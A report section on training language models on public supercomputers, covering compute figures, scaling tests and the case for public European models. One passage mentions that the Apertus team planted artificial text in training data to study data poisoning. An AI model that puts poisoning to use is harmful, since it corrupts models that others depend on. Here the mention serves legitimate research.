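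The trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory for its parameters, gradients and optimiser values. Dash and colleagues split each layer across the four accelerators in one node and divided the 128 layers into 64 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 64 nodes.

Such a long pipeline can waste much time while it fills and drains. The idle share is roughly the number of stages divided by the number of portions of text, so the team processed 1,600 portions in each step, which brings the idle share down to about 4%. A newer method of computing attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, raised the speed by up to 30%.

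The accelerators reached 38% of their peak with the smallest model, 36% with the middle one and 32% with the largest. These figures may slightly overstate the machine's efficiency, because Dash and colleagues counted the operations that the hardware performed and used activation checkpointing, which raised the hardware count for Poro by about a third. However, they write that their count closely agreed with the one calculated by formula.

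The trillion-parameter run lasted ten steps. With 2,048 tokens in each portion, it covered about 33 million tokens and took 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Dash and colleagues put the compute needed to train such a model on 20 trillion tokens at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 600,000 times as much as the run used. In their largest test, 1,536 accelerators ran at a combined 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed, the full training would take 20 years.

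Adding more accelerators would shorten this, but the team's way of adding them also enlarged each training step, which could not continue for long. In the weak-scaling test, the speed per accelerator did not drop as the count rose from 512 to 1,536. But each new copy of the model added 1,600 portions to each step, so at 1,536 accelerators a single step covered almost 20 million tokens. Dash and colleagues knew of no open model trained with steps of more than 16 million tokens, and they warned that training with very large steps can fail. When they held the step at about 16 million tokens, the largest configuration kept 87% of its efficiency.

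A compute cap would hardly affect such tests. A limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run leaves room for 5,000 runs like the ten-step one, even if they all count together. But a test gives its team tuned software and a list of settings that work. Dash and colleagues offered theirs as a blueprint for others, including users of Aurora, and anyone with enough machine time could use the software and settings for a full run.

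### AxoNN on three machines

A university group ran the largest of the tests on American and European public machines. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) describe running AxoNN, their open training software, on Frontier and Perlmutter in the United States and Alps in Switzerland. They had an INCITE award and entered the work for the Gordon Bell Prize, which honours achievements in supercomputing. Each test lasted ten steps, and they averaged the time of the last eight.

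AxoNN splits each matrix multiplication along three dimensions, where the usual method uses one, and adds data parallelism as a fourth. The chips can then be arranged in many ways, so the group wrote a model to predict how long each arrangement would spend on communication and tested only the most promising ones. AxoNN also starts sending data while the chips are still calculating. On Frontier, the better arrangements alone made training 13 to 45% faster than the group's baseline.

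The table shows weak-scaling results from Singh and colleagues, with each MI250X counted as one accelerator.

| Machine | Accelerators | Parameters | Speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 256 | 5 billion | 40 | 41% |
| Frontier | 4,096 | 80 billion | 571 | 36% |
| Frontier | 8,192 | 160 billion | 1,020 | 32% |
| Frontier | 16,384 | 320 billion | 1,381 | 22% |
| Perlmutter | 4,096 | 40 billion | 620 | 49% |
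| Alps | 6,144 | 60 billion | 1,423 | 23% |

Communication was the main limit on Frontier. Up to about 4,096 accelerators, each chip lost little speed, but the last doubling, from 8,192 to 16,384, raised total speed by only 35%. Part of the shortfall at every size comes from the chips themselves. In the group's test of large matrix multiplication alone, a single MI250X reached only 65% of AMD's advertised peak, while an A100 reached 90% of its own peak.

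Software could also waste much of a chip's speed without anyone noticing. In the 320-billion-parameter model, one type of matrix multiplication ran at 6% of peak speed because AMD's library handled that data layout badly. AxoNN now tests three layouts during the first step and keeps the fastest, which cut this model's computing time per step from 30 seconds to 13.

Singh and colleagues used their measurements to predict how long full training runs on 2 trillion tokens would take. On 4,096 chips, a model with 80 billion parameters would take 25.5 days and one with 640 billion would take 15 months. By the standard formula, the first prediction implies 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about a quarter less than the speed in the table for the same model and number of chips. Activation checkpointing, which they also used, would explain a gap of that size. If that is the cause, the top speed on Frontier corresponds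 to about 10^18 FLOP/s of useful training. The second prediction also deserves caution, because Singh and colleagues put strong-scaling efficiency above 90% for both models, but by their own figures the larger one ran only about eleven times as fast on sixteen times as many chips, an efficiency closer to 70%.

The group then used Frontier to train already trained models further on Wikipedia articles. The models were versions of Meta's Llama with 7 to 405 billion parameters and a small open model with 1 billion. The group gave each model the beginning of an article and checked whether it could reproduce the last 50 tokens exactly. After six passes over the articles, models with up to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of them. Llama 2 with 70 billion had memorised 47%, and Llama 3.1 of the same size 67%. The 70-billion models memorised about 5% after a single pass, so removing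 duplicates from the training text would not prevent memorisation, which is a concern for privacy and copyright. Leaving random tokens out of the training signal reduced memorisation to about the level of articles that the group had not trained on.

The experiment needed large models because the effect appears only in them, but it took little compute. For the model with 405 billion parameters, the group ran a hundred steps on 64 accelerators. If each sequence had 2,048 tokens, that is about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than Oak Ridge used for ten steps with a trillion parameters. Meta had already trained the model, which took far more compute, so such research would need a science exemption only if the cap counted Meta's training too.

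### Science models on Frontier

Oak Ridge researchers also trained models for scientists to use. Junqi Yin and colleagues presented FORGE, a suite of open language models, in 2023. Singh and colleagues estimate from FORGE's published plots that training a 1.44-billion-parameter version reached 28 or 29% of peak speed on 1,024 of Frontier's accelerators, or about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

At that speed, the machine could train a model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter in less than 40 minutes, using about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. This is almost the same amount of computing as the ten steps with a trillion parameters. A FLOP count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a laboratory has finished training a small model or barely begun training a huge one.

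*AstroMLab 3* (2024) describes an astronomy model with 8 billion parameters that another team trained on Frontier. Its builders claim that it matches OpenAI's GPT-4o in that field. They used 184 nodes (736 accelerators), less than 2% of the machine's nodes, and went through their text twice. They kept Llama 3.1's token vocabulary because adding a token for every astronomy paper's identifier would have made the vocabulary much bigger.

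### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

Many of the laboratories in this field belong to the Trillion Parameter Consortium, named after the size of model its members hoped to build for science. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), a presentation by a researcher at Argonne, describes it as an international collaboration of more than 80 organisations. The membership list from October 2024 includes the American national laboratories, Finland's CSC, the supercomputing centres in Barcelona and Jülich, the Swiss centre that runs Alps, and Japan's RIKEN. It also includes AMD, Intel, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft Research.

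The activities Thakur lists are general meetings, hackathons, workshops and fortnightly talks. These let members exchange methods without agreeing on a single model or pooling their machines. Members trained models in their own projects, and Argonne's was the one most closely associated with the trillion-parameter goal.

An exemption based on the type of institution would run into difficulty here because the consortium's public laboratories and commercial members work on the same problem and share what they learn. Compute that only the laboratories may use could still benefit the companies.

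### AuroraGPT: the announcement and the project

In 2023 the press reported that Argonne was training a model with a trillion parameters, but the work was closer to a scaling test. Afifi-Sabet, in *The GPT to rule them all*, called the model ScienceGPT and cited an Intel vice president, Ogi Brkic, who said that it would combine text, code, scientific results and papers. Training could take months. Aurora was still unfinished, and Afifi-Sabet reported that the project could use only 256 of its roughly 10,000 nodes for the time being and that Intel and Argonne were testing on 64.

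Argonne pays for AuroraGPT, the project that followed, from a research fund it can spend on projects of its choice. The project has also received computing time on Aurora through INCITE. According to ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs Aurora, the INCITE project plans models with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. Rick Stevens leads it, with Ian Foster as his deputy.

Argonne National Laboratory's *About AuroraGPT* describes eight working groups, which cover planning, data, pretraining, evaluation, post-training, inference (running finished models for users), distribution and communication. Thakur says the long-term goal is a model that handles several kinds of data, reasons about science and can produce new insights. He also lists more modest outcomes, such as reusable software and a test of whether scientific papers and datasets improve a model otherwise trained on web data.

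The team has finished pretraining AuroraGPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, this took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The Allen Institute's OLMo builders had already compared training runs on AMD and Nvidia chips, using a model of almost exactly the same size and almost exactly as much text. Argonne did roughly the same training on Intel chips.

### General text and scientific text

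Thakur describes a three-part collection: general text, about 100 million scientific papers, and scientific data such as records of chemical compounds and proteins. The main source of general text is Dolma, a public collection from the Allen Institute, which he says has 2 trillion tokens. ALCF's *LLMs on Aurora* (2025) lists Dolma's contents as web pages, code, books, Wikipedia and a set of open-access papers.

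Scientific papers are harder to use than web pages. Most are PDF files, and a program has to recover the formulas and the order of the text. The programs that do this well are slow, so Argonne wrote software that estimates each document's complexity and chooses a suitable parser. The same paper may also appear in several archives. The standard method of finding near-duplicates did not scale to hundreds of millions of documents, so the team developed a faster one that needs less memory.

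Language models learn from text, so datasets have to be converted first. The team uses other language models to write a short description of each database record, because a fixed template, though simpler, produces millions of nearly identical sentences. These models tend to skip some fields unless they are instructed to consider every one.

It is unclear how much of this material went into the 7-billion-parameter model. The model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the same size Thakur gives for Dolma alone, and he speaks of models trained on "standard and enhanced datasets". It may therefore have been trained mostly on the general collection, with the scientific papers reserved for later models. If so, AuroraGPT-7B is a general model by any definition based on training text, even though a science programme built it for scientists.

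### Training on Aurora

Aurora uses Intel accelerators known as Ponte Vecchio. Each node has six, and the software treats each one as two devices, called tiles. The team adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, which had been used to train BLOOM on Nvidia chips and the Finnish models on AMD chips, to run on Intel's. The team started on Polaris, an older Argonne machine with Nvidia chips, and kept using it alongside Aurora.

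ALCF's *AuroraGPT* describes the problems the developers had. Before each run, the software had to build an index of the 2 trillion tokens, which at first took about an hour. The developers had to restart often, so the delay slowed all their other work, and they eventually cut it to two minutes. They based the model on the design of Meta's Llama 3 but changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit the chips. The first training runs were unstable, and the team had to find the causes before it could complete a long run. It also put considerable effort into converting checkpoints between Megatron-DeepSpeed and the format that most users of open models expect.

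An Intel team later published a more detailed account of training on Aurora, *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026). The team used 256 nodes to train two models on 4 trillion tokens each. Mula-1B is dense and has 1.3 billion parameters. Mula-7B-A1B is sparse and has 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion are active, so each model took about the same compute, 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The sparse model averaged 67.0 on nine tests and the dense one 60.3. The sparse model matched the dense model's final score after an eighth of its training. Its final average was close to the 68.5 scored by the Allen Institute's OLMoE, which has the same design and was trained on about 30% more tokens from the same collection.

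Much of the work went into keeping the runs going. The file system could hang when thousands of tiles tried to load the model at once, so Vooturi and colleagues read it once and sent it to the tiles over the network. Some nodes crashed, while others kept running but produced invalid numbers, which could spread to the whole model and ruin the saved checkpoints. The software now checks every tile for such values and, if it finds any, stops the run and replaces the faulty node with a spare. The team also kept two checkpoints and overwrote them in turn, so that a failure during a save would not destroy both.

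Vooturi and colleagues also trained sparse models with 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters, but they stopped each after 100 billion tokens because they only wanted to show that training worked at these sizes. These runs fall between a scaling test and a finished model. The largest model was trained on less than half a token per parameter, but with 10 billion active parameters it took 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 30 times as much as the ten-step run on Frontier. When the team increased the number of tiles for this model from 384 to 12,288, just under a tenth of Aurora, each tile kept about 90% of its original speed. This measures how well the run scaled, and a slow program can also scale well.

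### Evaluation

Argonne has done a lot of work on testing models as scientific assistants. Its method combines multiple-choice questions, open problems, supervised experiments in which scientists work with a model on a task, and studies of how scientists use models in their normal work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote one set of 4,425 astronomy questions, five for each of 885 review articles, and people checked 200 of the questions. Thakur considers this test almost or entirely exhausted because the best models now answer nearly every question correctly. A harder test, SciCode, has 80 programming problems from several sciences, divided into 338 smaller steps.

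In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day testing language models on their own research problems. They tried more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 answers. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI staff attended in person. According to Thakur, one aim was to help those companies improve their models, which would help the laboratories.

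Thakur reports no scores for AuroraGPT itself, but he shows that by September 2025 Argonne was running four post-trained versions for its researchers. Some were adapted to follow instructions, and others were trained on human preferences between answers. The date codes in their names suggest the team made three of them in January and February 2025. The same service offered about 30 models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and open-weight models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba.

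AuroraGPT-7B was probably not the best of these models for most purposes. Meta used more than eight times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 8B, which Argonne's scientists could use through the same service. At this stage, the project was valuable mainly for the experience of building a model and for software that other Aurora users could adopt.

### Why the model was so much smaller than the announcement

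A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,400 times the compute of AuroraGPT-7B. The difference has several documented causes. Aurora was incomplete at the time of the announcement, and Argonne and Intel deliberately started on a small part of it. ALCF documents slow preprocessing, unstable early runs and limitations in the software for Intel's chips. Vooturi and colleagues document node failures and an overloaded file system, but in a different team's runs.

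The work on scientific text is also well documented, but it is less clear that it delayed the first model. If AuroraGPT-7B was trained mainly on Dolma, its training text was available from the start. A staff shortage may also have caused delay, but that is a guess. The project has eight groups and relies on a laboratory's internal fund, and Foster and the project manager, Rinku Gupta, each appear twice in Thakur's list of leaders. This suggests a small team but doesn't prove that more people would have sped up the work.

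Shared machine time is a poor explanation for how long the 7-billion-parameter model took. If each of Aurora's accelerators sustained a modest 10^14 FLOP/s, the completed training run would take about 39,000 node-hours, or six days on 256 nodes. A typical INCITE award is at least 500,000 node-hours. Even with many failed attempts, the team probably spent far more time preparing the software than on the final run.

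Machine time would have been the deciding constraint on the model in the announcement. An INCITE award of 2 million node-hours, the top of the program's usual range, provides about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the same rate. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take 28 such awards. Training it on only 2 trillion tokens would still take almost three, and that would be too little data to make good use of a model that large.

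Argonne may also never have meant to start with a trillion parameters. Thakur describes a plan to grow gradually from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion and beyond, with each model informing the design of the next. In that case, the press mistook the long-term goal for the current project, and the 7-billion-parameter model was the first step. Training a 400-billion-parameter model, the size named in the INCITE plan, on 2 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than one of the largest typical awards could supply. The Energy Department's later Genesis Mission is a separate attempt to organise AI for science across all its laboratories.

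## Apertus, ALIA and the first models on JUPITER, 2024 to 2026

In September 2025 a group of Swiss institutions released Apertus, a general model in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They had trained it on the public supercomputer Alps. By the standard formula, the larger version took 75 times as much compute as AuroraGPT-7B.

By then, Spain had released ALIA-40B, another European team was working on EuroLLM-22B, and JUPITER in Germany was taking its first users. The largest of these projects used far more compute than BigScience or the Finnish teams had. Their builders also gave reasons beyond research, such as complying with the law and depending less on foreign companies.

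### Apertus on Alps

EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich led the project (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The third main partner was the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs Alps and granted the computing time. Researchers from several other Swiss universities contributed, and two of the advisers came from a law firm.

Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, four to a node. Each chip combines a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. CSCS set aside about 1,500 nodes as a separate virtual cluster for machine learning, so it could delay system updates there during training while installing them for other users.

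The team started training the larger model on 2,048 chips. After 4.4 trillion tokens, it doubled both the number of chips and the amount of text per step. It also extended the run from the planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. The 4,096 chips were 38% of Alps, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the project the most significant workload the machine had run.

Apertus's developers put the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter model at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The standard formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, about 7% less. The developers added up the operations in each part of the model, including attention, which the formula leaves out. With Apertus's dimensions and sequences of 4,096 tokens, attention adds about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the difference of 4.4 × 10^23. The gap would be larger for a model trained on longer sequences. A rule with a limit in FLOP should therefore specify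 how to count operations, though a 7% difference would matter only to a developer planning a run just below the limit.

The formula gives the same figure for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Meta's second-largest model of 2024. A public machine had therefore supplied as much training compute as Meta used for that model a year earlier. The smaller Apertus took another 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than BLOOM took.

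The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures, loading times and the slow early weeks. At full size, each chip processed 723 tokens per second, or about 3.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s by the formula, which is 31% of the H100's peak. A run at that speed on 4,096 chips would take 59 days. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days, or about 8.8 million GPU-hours (2.2 million node-hours). EuroHPC's Regular Access grants at most 1.8 million node-hours, and typical INCITE awards go up to 2 million. Training a model like Apertus on chips of this speed therefore takes slightly more computing time than scientists can ordinarily get.

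### Keeping the run going

Training went more smoothly than the team had expected, with no large jumps in the model's error. An invalid number appeared once in the larger model, probably because of a hardware fault, so the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained on the same text again.

The machine caused more trouble. Training speed varied widely at first, partly because the shared file system was too slow and partly because a fault in Nvidia's driver flooded some processor cores with interrupts. The engineers moved the data to flash storage and switched off the driver feature responsible. They also patched the Linux kernel, which had been crashing nodes. The GH200's processor and GPU can use each other's memory, so the operating system sometimes occupied GPU memory that the training program needed. CSCS added a check that at least 90% of a node's GPU memory was free before the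 node could join a job.

Failures still occurred every few hours. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. BLOOM's builders had saved one every three hours, on a tenth as many chips. A job could run for at most 48 hours, and each job queued the next one once it had started properly.

Training also scaled well to more chips. When the team went from 32 chips to 4,096 and kept the amount of text per step constant, efficiency fell only to 80%. Hatanpää had reached the same figure on LUMI with a sixteenfold increase in chips, although with much less text per step, which makes scaling harder.

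While training the smaller model, the team switched many of the calculations to 8-bit numbers, which raised the speed by 26%. After about 300 billion tokens the error rose sharply, so the team discarded that stretch of training and returned to the 16-bit format BF16.

Changes to the model's design and its optimiser worked better. In trials with 3 billion parameters, the new recipe needed 30 to 40% fewer tokens than a standard one to reach the same training error. The team published the recipe and the code. Other developers can use them to get a better model from the same number of FLOP, an improvement that a compute cap would not measure.

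### Rules for the training text

Apertus's training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The team used only openly available sources and tried to respect owners who object to AI training. Website owners can state such objections in a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that automated crawlers should not visit. Developers who respect the file usually follow the version in place when the crawler visited, which may have been years before the owner knew about language models.

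The Swiss team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the largest sites, up to a million in English and a million in other languages. If a site blocked any of the main AI crawlers, the team removed its text from every collection back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The team treated sites without a robots.txt file as usable, so owners could opt out but their consent was not required.

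The team also excluded code without a permissive licence and replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. In nine languages, it removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed these rules to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for training data.

To keep the models from reproducing their training text verbatim, the software left 2% of the tokens out of the training signal, much as Singh's group had done on Frontier. The team tested this by planting passages from old books in the training text, some up to 128 times. The finished models generally could not reproduce them. The exceptions were famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which appear in many places on the web in slightly different layouts. The software skipped different tokens in each version, so the models could learn the full text by combining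 several versions.

The team also added a little artificial text to the training data for research on data poisoning, in which someone manipulates a model by tampering with that data. The training run that produced a general assistant was therefore also a scientific experiment, which required a large model and long training.

### What Apertus can do

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the Apertus models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the larger model averaged 67.5 on tests of general language understanding, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B (67.3). On tests of factual knowledge it averaged 58.9, below Llama (66.7) and Qwen2.5 72B (72.5), a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

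The team also wrote its own test of knowledge about Switzerland, in English and the four national languages. The larger Apertus scored 60.2 and the smaller one 62.1. Two foreign models similar in size to the larger Apertus scored higher, the American Llama 3.1 70B with 68.6 and the Chinese Qwen2.5 72B with 72.7, even though Apertus was designed with many languages and Swiss users in mind. Apertus did beat Llama 3.3 70B in every test of translation between German and six varieties of Romansh, the smallest national language.

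The larger Apertus took almost nine times as much compute as the smaller one but scored only two points higher on factual knowledge. It also barely improved in the last phase of training, when models usually gain a lot. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that their learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) was too low, but they had no time to test other values at that scale. If they are right, this could also explain why the larger model gained so little from the extra compute.

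Apertus's developers did not try to make the model resist users who set out to trick it, because they reasoned that anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. They tested by hand whether it would help with chemical, biological and other weapons, and found nothing they thought justified delaying the release.

### ALIA-40B

ALIA is the Spanish government's programme of public AI models. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) trained the programme's largest model on MareNostrum 5, the EuroHPC machine it runs. According to BSC's *ALIA-40b Model Card*, the model has 40.4 billion parameters. BSC trained it on 9.37 trillion tokens in 35 European languages and 92 programming languages, using 1,024 and later 2,048 of the machine's 4,480 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. The formula gives 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the figure for Apertus.

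BSC published a first version early in 2025, after training it on 6.9 trillion tokens. The training had taken more than eight months, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*. At the per-chip speed later reached in training Apertus, 1,024 GPUs would have needed about two months. The Spanish run was either much slower or not continuous, so a project's length is a poor guide to its compute.

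The team halved the share of English and code and doubled that of Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. These four languages together make up about 20% of the text, according to datos.gob.es' *ALIA and foundational models*. Even with 35 languages, BSC had to repeat its text, training on a first collection of 2.4 trillion tokens 1.6 times and on a revised one of 2.68 trillion tokens twice.

Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, recommends 10 to 20 training tokens per parameter for the best reasoning and presents ALIA's ratio of more than 200 as a special strategy. This misreads the advice that BigScience received too late. A ratio of about 20 gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but a model of a given size keeps improving well beyond that ratio. As the table shows, developers now often train smaller models for longer, because smaller models are cheaper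 to run. The table's compute figures come from the standard formula, and its ratios are tokens divided by parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 2 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 177 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| ALIA-40B | 40.4 billion | 9.37 trillion | 232 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
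| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The first ALIA-40B could only continue text. *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (Spanish Government, 2025) says that a version that follows instructions came out in December 2025 and that the model suits Spain's social and cultural characteristics.

BSC called the first version of ALIA-40B the most advanced public multilingual model in Europe. The claim is hard to check because neither the Swiss team nor EuroLLM's builders included the model in their comparisons. The Swiss team did test Salamandra 7B, a smaller related model from Barcelona, which averaged 52.0 on six tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 58.8 for Apertus 8B.

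### EuroLLM-22B

Researchers at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the University of Edinburgh, Paris-Saclay, the Sorbonne and several companies built EuroLLM-22B for the 24 official languages of the EU and 11 others. The technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), credits three EuroHPC grants for the computing time but does not name a machine in its acknowledgements. Training the model took less than a tenth of Apertus's compute, which would be about 500,000 GPU-hours at the same speed per chip.

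The team trained the model in three phases and kept the best text for the later ones. A classifier rated each web page's educational value from 0 to 5, and the team sorted the pages into three tiers by score. In the last phase, they also increased the amount of text the model can process at once from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Other companies' models generated some of EuroLLM-22B's training text. Alibaba's Qwen models rewrote mathematics problems, answered them and graded the answers. For fine-tuning, the team had several open models, including DeepSeek's, Meta's and Alibaba's, answer the same questions, and used a scoring model to pick the best answer. Unlike Poro 2, EuroLLM-22B started from random parameters, but it gained some of what other models had learned because it was trained on their answers. Neither counting new training nor counting total compute would include this contribution.

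### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium that aims to build open models for Europe. Several of its people had worked on Poro. Peter Sarlin, who heads AMD Silo AI, co-leads the consortium, and Sampo Pyysalo's group at Turku takes part.

In May 2025 the consortium received 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI for one year, through a Finnish call for very large projects. OpenEuroLLM (2025) said it would use them to train small models, so that it could compare ways of filtering and mixing text and choose a model design. It had not yet produced any large models.

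If each of these hours covers a whole MI250X, the grant provides about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP at the speed Poro reached. That is about as much compute as BLOOM used and about a sixteenth of what Apertus used. The team could run many small experiments with it but would need other grants to train a model of Apertus's size.

Sarlin welcomed the grant partly because LUMI runs on AMD chips, which he thinks makes Europe's infrastructure more diverse and resilient. He works for AMD, so he has an interest in saying this, but OLMo's twin runs support the technical part of his claim.

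### JUPITER

JUPITER's first users got access in May 2025, and the machine formally opened in September. *JUPITER AI Factory gets underway* (2025) gave February 2026 as the expected date for full technical acceptance. Language models were part of the plan from the start, and ITPro's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer, Jupiter, is now live* lists multilingual ones among the intended uses, along with climate and medical research.

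So far, plans are much better documented than finished models. Slides from the Jülich centre, published by Regione Emilia-Romagna, present one language model, Dragon LLM. According to the slides, the company Lingua Custodia trained it on JUPITER and on Leonardo, an Italian EuroHPC machine. The slide on the model doesn't give its size or how much of the training ran on JUPITER, so the share of JUPITER it used is unknown.

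A domain model gives a better idea of how much computing time one group can get. According to ChatAI's *Inside JUPITER*, brain researchers trained a model on 6.5 petabytes of data from 21 brains, using 4,096 of JUPITER's chips for less than five days. Apertus used the same number and type of chips, but on JUPITER they make up only a sixth of the machine. At Apertus's speed per chip, five days would provide 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, equal to the entire training compute of EuroLLM-22B. An allocation reasonable for neuroscience is therefore large enough to train a general model of moderate size.

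More language models are likely to follow. JUPITER is the centre of one of the EU's 19 AI Factories, whose partners include the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Europe's AI Booster* says the institute contributes its experience with models such as Teuken-7B, a model for European languages that a German project trained on JUWELS Booster, an older machine at Jülich. ISC High Performance's *The JUPITER AI Factory* (2026) names start-ups, smaller companies and industry as users, along with science and the public sector. The Jülich centre is also preparing an additional module for running trained models, according to insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025).

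### How the models compare in 2026

Critics of public European models can point to their scores. The results in the next table come from *EuroLLM-22B*. All the models in it were post-trained, and none used a separate reasoning mode. The first two columns give scores on difficult multiple-choice questions, in English and in the EU's official languages. Translation is scored on a different scale, where small differences matter more.

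| Model | Questions, English | Questions, EU languages | Mathematics | Programming | Translation, EU languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 50.8 | 46.8 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 83.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 41.9 | 37.8 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 76.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66.5 | 58.9 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 67.4 | 65.6 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.4 | 68.0 | 74.6 | 71.1 | 82.2 |
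| Gemma 3 27B | 66.6 | 61.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 74.1 | 71.3 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 81.8 |

Except in translation, both public models score far below every other model in the table, including on questions in European languages. The other models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap to the best open-weight models of late 2026 is probably wider. EuroLLM's developers concede that their models trail the best open-weight ones.

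A shortage of compute explains only part of this. The Brussels Times' *EU launches supercomputer to boost AI development* reports a Stanford count of 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. It also quotes José María Cela of the Barcelona centre as saying that a model's performance depends directly on the computing power behind it. But Llama 3.3 leads the larger Apertus by almost 30 points on the English questions, even though the two have the same number of parameters and were trained on about the same amount of text.

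Part of the gap opened after pretraining. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most competing models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which particularly helps with mathematics and code, and that they had not yet applied it to Apertus. EuroLLM's developers raised their model's programming score from 43.1 to 53.9 with a better fine-tuning dataset, without a new pretraining run.

Post-training probably also explains why EuroLLM-22B, trained with less than a tenth of the compute, beat the larger Apertus on 14 of the 18 tests in English and the EU languages. Before post-training, Apertus was ahead. The Swiss team excluded fine-tuning data whose licences were too restrictive, which may explain some of Apertus's disadvantage. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden Apertus but allowed EuroLLM-22B, the more capable assistant on these tests.

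### Are they worth building?

The builders mainly reply that their models are open in ways most rivals are not. Meta, Google and Alibaba publish parameters but not the training text. The Swiss team published its code, intermediate checkpoints and the means to reconstruct the training text, so outsiders can examine how it trained the model. EuroLLM's builders also released much of their data and code, and they call their model the strongest fully open European one. It did lead that group in their comparison, but the only other fully open European models they included were the two versions of Apertus.

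OLMo weakens this reply. The Allen Institute also publishes its training text, and its 32-billion-parameter model scores far above both European models on everything in the table except translation. Openness therefore doesn't excuse low scores on those tests. On a newer translation test, however, the institute's model scored 57.2, compared with 80.9 for EuroLLM-22B and 82.0 for Apertus. A researcher who needs a fully open model to translate Latvian or Maltese has good reason to choose a European one.

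The language argument is weaker for users who do not need the training text. Google's Gemma 3 translates between European languages about as well as EuroLLM-22B and answers questions in them better. If a language still lacks a good model, developers can continue pretraining an existing one, as the Poro 2 team did, using about 1% of the total compute. The case for training from scratch is strongest for very small languages such as Romansh, which large companies have little reason to support, but continued pretraining might be enough even for those.

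Legal compliance is a better reason to train a model from scratch. A team that continues training someone else's model inherits whatever data the developer used, and usually cannot find out what it was. Public authorities and hospitals may need a model whose training data they can defend in court. They may accept Apertus's lower scores if it is good enough for the task.

Independence is harder to assess. If the makers of Llama and Qwen stopped publishing new models, Europe could keep using the ones it had already downloaded. It would fall behind over time, though, and then a team that had already trained a large model would be valuable. The independence is also incomplete, because Apertus, ALIA-40B and JUPITER all depend on Nvidia's chips, and EuroLLM's builders relied on American and Chinese models for their fine-tuning data.

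Only openness is a mainly scientific reason, which matters for a science exemption. A government that wants a model in its own language, or one that no foreign company can withdraw, would want it even if researchers learned nothing from building it. Yet it would train that model on the same machines and with the same university staff as a project meant purely for research.

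## The Genesis Mission and the Energy Department's own models, 2024 to 2026

The US Department of Energy wanted AI for its 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons. In July 2024 it proposed a programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The laboratories would prepare their scientific data for AI, expand their computers, and train and test their own AI models for research, energy and defence. A Senate bill to authorise the programme did not become law.

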